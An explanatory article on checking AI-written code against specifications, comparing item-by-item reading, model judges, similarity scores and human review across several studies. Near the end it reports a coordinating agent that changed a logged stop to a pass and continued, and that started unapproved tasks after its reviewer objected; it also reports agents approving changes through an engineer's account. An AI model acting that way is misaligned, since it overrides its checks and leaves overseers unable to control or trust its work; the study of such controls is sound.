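A reader asked whether a whole program follows a whole specification is likely to judge by general impression, and a program with one wrong line still gives a good impression. It is more careful to break the specification into statements that are each true or false of the code. The reader then finds the code for each statement and marks it as met, partly met, absent or contradicted.

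| Statement | Relevant code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude participants under 18 | `df["age_at_enrolment"] >= 18` | Met |
| Split the data by patient | `ShuffleSplit`, `splitter.split(df)` | Contradicted: the code splits by row, and each row is a visit |
| 80% for training, 20% for testing | `test_size=0.2` | Met, if 20% means 20% of visits |
| Five random seeds | `for seed in range(5)` | Met |
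| Report macro-F1 | `average="macro"` | Met |

The wording of the question affects whether a reader notices the fault. A reader asked "Does the code split the data into training and test sets?" will answer yes for the faulty program. If the question is "By what unit does the code split the data?", the reader has to work out the answer, "by row", and compare it with "by patient".

The reader also has to know that the table has one row per visit, which is in neither the specification nor the program. A reader who assumed one row per patient would mark the second statement as met. A team should therefore give a judge a description of the data as well as the two texts.

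Checking the code against a list of statements can't reveal additions, because no statement mentions them. To find additions, the reader goes through the code and asks which statement each step serves. For example, a line that drops outliers is an addition because it serves none of the five statements.

The results shouldn't be averaged. The hospital program meets four statements out of five, or 80%, and is still unfaithful.

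### What this kind of reading finds

*SA-Bench* applies the method to code that agents write from machine-learning papers. It divides 30 papers into 1,491 statements, about 50 per paper. Each statement describes a single implementation decision, comes from an identifiable passage and can be checked by reading the code. The statements cover four kinds of drift, and the table gives the average score for each, where 1 means fully faithful.

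| Kind of drift | What the statements cover | Statements | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Settings, thresholds, layer sizes | 523 | 0.290 |
| Method | Formulas, algorithm steps, interfaces | 503 | 0.244 |
| Order | Steps that must follow one another | 165 | 0.190 |
| Protocol | Datasets, baselines, measures, comparisons | 300 | 0.160 |

Language models drafted the statements and people reviewed every one, rejecting about 17% and revising many more. Some drafts presented a detail of a cited method as part of the paper's own method, and others turned a reported result into an instruction. If the hospital group has a model split its specification into statements, the person who approved the specification should check them.

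GPT-5.5 then searched each program for the relevant code and scored every statement at one of five levels. The researchers checked 200 of these scores against the evidence and agreed with about 87%. They seem to have been able to see the judge's scores as they checked, which may have made agreement more likely. Most disagreements were about whether a method was incomplete or missing.

When code must satisfy every statement in a specification, even a low error rate per statement adds up. Suppose a judge wrongly faults 2% of the statements that a program meets, and its errors are independent. A program that meets every statement then has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm with five statements, and about a 64% chance with 50.

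The agents drifted very often. Four models, each running in three kinds of agent software, scored 0.221 on average, and the best combination scored 0.301. The judge gave a zero in 39% of its 17,892 judgements, meaning that the code was missing or contradicted the paper. A keyword search of the judge's explanations gives a rough estimate that in about 41% of the zeros, the code had recognisable names but did something else. Similarity scores are poorly suited to catching such code, because matching names can raise the score whatever the code does. All four models are well behind the best available in December 2026, so current agents probably drift less.

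### When the specification arrives in pieces

Yan, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When the Specification Emerges*, studied what happens when an agent never sees the whole specification at once. They divided the methods of 20 machine-learning papers into 371 components and had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, implement each paper twice, once with the full paper provided at the start and once with the design revealed over about 60 successive requests.

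A model judge scored each component as absent (0), wrong (1), simplified (2), equivalent (3, a different form with the same behaviour) or faithful (4). Yan and colleagues also measured how much of the separate modules' code the final program reused.

| Agent and condition | Average component score (0–4) | Share of module code reused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, full paper | 3.031 | 0.303 |
| Claude Code, step by step | 2.718 | 0.149 |
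| Codex, full paper | 3.245 | 0.289 |
| Codex, step by step | 3.242 | 0.148 |

The main measure gives equal weight to the component scores and module reuse. By that measure, step-by-step disclosure did worse on 16 of the 20 papers with Claude Code and on 14 with Codex. But reusing modules isn't part of faithfulness unless the specification requires it. On the component scores alone, Claude Code's score fell by about a tenth and Codex's hardly fell.

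In one example, the update rule settled on in the requests had three parts, and the agent wrote a module for it. The final program bypassed that module and left out one of the parts. A reader who searched for the rule could find the module and wrongly mark the statement as met, so the reader also has to check that the program uses the code. A similarity score has the same weakness, since unused code is still part of the text.

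Yan and colleagues reduced the loss with a tool that records each design decision and reminds the agent of the relevant ones before every request. On Claude Code, it raised the number of fully faithful components from 118 to 181.

They also tested the judge more strictly than *SA-Bench* did. Two people independently scored 120 components without seeing each other's scores or the judge's. Yan and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa,

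$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

where *O*ᵢⱼ is the number of components that one rater scored *i* and the other scored *j*, and *E*ᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. A disagreement of four levels counts 16 times as much as a disagreement of one.

The two people had a kappa of 0.930 with each other, and the judge had 0.927 with one and 0.882 with the other. The people gave the same score 88.3% of the time, and the judge matched them 91.7% and 86.7% of the time. So on this task the judge was about as consistent with each person as they were with each other. Its most common serious error was marking a component as absent when the repository contained relevant code, probably because it could inspect the repository only eight times per component.

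With the full paper, Claude Code earned 76% of the available points in Yan and colleagues' evaluation, while no combination in *SA-Bench* earned more than about 30%. Yan and colleagues scored only the method and mostly left out numerical settings, whereas *SA-Bench* also requires every dataset and baseline. The agents and scoring levels differ as well. A percentage from item-by-item reading therefore means little without the list of statements and the scoring rules.

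### Judging a description of the change

*From Code Review to Code Critique* describes Meta's ARCTIC system, in which a model judges a back-translation instead of the code. One model uses the developer's conversation with the coding agent, the change's title and summary, and linked documents to infer what the developer wanted, without seeing the code. Another lists in words what the code change does, without seeing the developer's summary. A third compares the two texts and gives a drift score from 0 to 100, divided into five bands. ARCTIC differs from SBC mainly in using a model instead of a formula to compare the texts.

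People rated 118 changes on the same scale, with 18 to 31 changes in each band. ARCTIC assigned the same band as they did only 64.4% of the time, but its quadratically weighted kappa with them was 0.907 because most errors were small. With linear weights, kappa falls to 0.776. ARCTIC matched the human rating for 83% of the changes in the best band and 84% in the worst, but only 35% and 36% in the bands for moderate and significant drift.

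A checkpoint needs only one boundary, between changes to accept and changes to flag. The reported precision and recall imply that ARCTIC put 21 changes in the best band, "perfect alignment", and that people had put 20 of those in the same band. A team that accepted only that band would have accepted one of the 94 changes that people judged to have some drift, and flagged four of the 24 they judged to have none.

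At those rates, a team checking 1,000 programs, 100 of them unfaithful, would flag about 250 and accept one unfaithful program. The hypothetical similarity check described earlier flagged 240 and accepted 40 unfaithful ones. But the judge's miss rate is based on only one miss in 94, so the true rate could be nearly 6%. Many of the changes also involved major drift, which is easier to detect than a split by visit. A team would have to calibrate a judge on planted near-misses, as it would a similarity score.

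ARCTIC's scoring rules would also need changing for research code, because they penalise an unrequested change only if it is risky or clearly outside the request. A judge might rate dropping outliers as helpful, even though it would change the hospital group's result without approval.

Meta used ARCTIC's signals to let some authors submit changes without prior review by another engineer. Meta attributed no defects to those changes, but authors or colleagues later reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. Authors who saw the drift score reduced drift between versions by 5.76 points more than authors who didn't. However, the authors who saw the score had chosen to use the interface that displayed it, so they may simply have been more careful.

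### Where model judges go wrong

The cheapest way to check generated code is to have the model that wrote it do the checking. In *Articulate but Wrong*, Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026) had 11 models convert short functions from Python 2 to Python 3. Twenty of the functions used features whose meaning can change between the two versions. For example, `5/2` gives 2 in Python 2 and 2.5 in Python 3.

The models changed the behaviour of these functions in 262 of 660 attempts. Each model then judged its own conversions without being told whose they were, and together the models accepted 83 of the 262 (31.7%). Six models caught all of their own changes, while one missed all 25 of its changes. In one case, that model correctly explained that the division operator works differently in the two versions, then concluded that the behaviour was the same because the code used the same operator.

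A perfect catch rate doesn't prove good judgement, because a model that rejected everything would also catch every change. Reddy and colleagues didn't have other models judge the same conversions, so we can't tell whether a separate judge would have done better. The models tended to fail on the same functions, with an average correlation of 0.52 between pairs of models, which suggests that a different model might miss some of the same errors.

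In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) directly compare judges with embedding cosine. They wanted to know when a model reproduces the logic of a function from its training data. For several thousand Python functions, an agent ran the original and the model's version on about ten inputs. They counted a pair as equivalent if the results matched on at least 80% of inputs, then tested whether methods that need less computation could identify these pairs.

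With the cut-off set to wrongly pass 1% of non-equivalent pairs, the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 68% of the equivalent pairs, while measures of text overlap found 26% to 29%. Meeus and colleagues report that four embedding encoders also did substantially worse than the judges. The same Claude model found between 37% and 68% of the equivalent pairs, depending on its prompt.

The encoders' scores correlated closely with one another, at 0.89 to 0.96, so a second encoder would add little. The judges' scores correlated less closely, at 0.60 to 0.82, so a second judge would disagree with the first more often, which is useful if someone investigates the disagreements.

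These figures don't give error rates for a specification check. The study compared code with code, and 82% of the pairs didn't match on any input, so most of the non-equivalent pairs were easy to reject. Under the 80% rule, a near-miss could also count as equivalent.

Model judges' advantage over embedding similarity also depends on the encoder. In Ghoummaid and colleagues' experiments, the older judge GPT-4o ranked programs less accurately than MATCH, whose encoder had learned from test results. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4-turbo, the best of eight judges, still often misjudged whether Java and Python functions were correct. Those models are now old, but the results are a warning against using a small, cheap model as the judge.

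*Leakage-Resistant Evaluation of AI-Generated Database Specifications in Specification-Driven Migration* (2026) lists other known weaknesses of model judges, which can be sensitive to prompt wording and item order, favour longer texts or their own output, and give different answers on different runs. A docstring copied from the specification might therefore sway a judge as well as an encoder. Requiring the judge to cite executable lines for each statement should help, though none of these studies tested that.

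Agreement with people can also make a model judge look better than it is. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes earlier work in which model judges of code correlated fairly well with human scores but still disagreed with them in ways that varied by task. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) points out that on disputed items, a judge can agree with the majority of human raters more closely than the raters agree with one another.

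This may mean little. Suppose three people label each item right or wrong, and we keep only the items on which they split two to one. Any two of them then agree on a third of the items on average, while a judge that chose labels by coin toss would agree with the majority on half. Yan and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the judge with one person at a time.

### What a human approval shows

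People can judge consistently when they have a clear rubric, as the two who scored components for Yan and colleagues did, but ordinary review is less controlled.

People and automatic reviewers tend to raise different problems. In a sample of 2,000 human code reviews at Meta, 44.4% of the comments concerned correctness and 19.1% security. For Meta's existing AI reviewer, the figures were 25.5% and 2.0%, and nearly a third of its comments concerned best practices. On changes with a known problem, this reviewer's comments matched only 3.3% of the issues people had raised, and a newer version matched 9.7%. This may be partly because both versions looked for problems in general instead of checking a list of requirements.

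An approval doesn't prove that anyone read the code. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied the London startup Bashi AI, where Manji is the technical lead. From 3 October 2026, all 263 changes that people or their coding agents merged into the main branch had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, the only valid approval came from an AI agent using Manji's account. Manji made some of these decisions and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which.

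One of the company's two other engineers said that they usually read "a good part of the diff, but not every line" and have agents read the change, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checks the agents' findings and decides. This saves time, but it makes the engineer likely to miss whatever the agents missed.

Both engineers said their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data or boundary values. One ran a test five times and saw it fail three times, although the automatic check had passed. Two engineers are too few to generalise from, but a reviewer of the hospital program would also benefit from opening the data and seeing several rows per patient.

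Manji also found that conditions attached to an approval can be lost. An engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone first fix a figure, but GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix.

### Who acts on a finding

Finding drift is useful only if it stops the work. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) examined nine pieces of work, including programs, books and a research paper, from seven of their own projects. In their workflow, a person approves each stage, a reviewer agent checks each document against a fixed list of defects, and an executor agent may change only the files named in its task. After each block of tasks, a coordinating agent compares the files with an earlier inventory and is supposed to stop if it finds an undeclared change.

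The coordinating agent flagged 11 of 247 checks and stopped the work in four cases. Six of the 11 changes came from file-synchronisation software and only one from the executor. After one flagged change, the coordinating agent logged a stop, then ran a script to change it to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, and the agent continued to the next block anyway.

The reviewer agent had a similar problem. When the coordinating agent treated an ambiguous reply as permission to replace some figures in a book, the reviewer reported that nobody had approved the new tasks. The coordinating agent edited the tasks and started them within two minutes, without asking. The authors later had the change reversed. Almost all the controls were instructions to the same model they were meant to restrain, and Abdo and Brom suggest having ordinary software enforce them instead. A team using a model judge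 should likewise prevent the coding agent from editing the verdict or continuing after a failure.

The file check also has a narrow purpose. It would pass the hospital program, because the faulty split is in a file the agent was allowed to write.

The reviewer agent was more useful earlier in the process. In its first reviews, it reported at least one blocking defect in 15 of 20 documents, including all four specifications. Common defects were unsupported technical claims and acceptance criteria that depend on opinion. Nobody confirmed how many of the defects were real, but a criterion that depends on opinion can't become a checkable statement, and it takes less work to deal with that before any code exists. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much drift the workflow prevented.

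### Cost, speed and explanation

The costs in the table come from different tasks, so they show only the rough scale. The figures for judges come from ARCTIC's step of inferring intentions, Meta's AI code reviewers, and the reviewer agent that Abdo and Brom studied.

| | Similarity score | Model judge | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | One pass through an encoder for each text | About 8,000 to 420,000 tokens per review | A skilled person's time |
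| Time | About a second for a short program | About 20 seconds to 6 minutes | About 48 minutes in the banking study that InfoQ reports |
| Explanation | None, only a number | A result and a cited line for each statement, though the reasoning may be wrong | Reasons, and answers to follow-up questions |
| Same result when repeated | Yes, or very nearly | Not always | Not always |
| Typical misses | Small edits, substituted methods, code with misleading names | Code it doesn't find, mistakes it shares with the code's author, moderate drift | Lines nobody read, problems that a reviewing agent missed |
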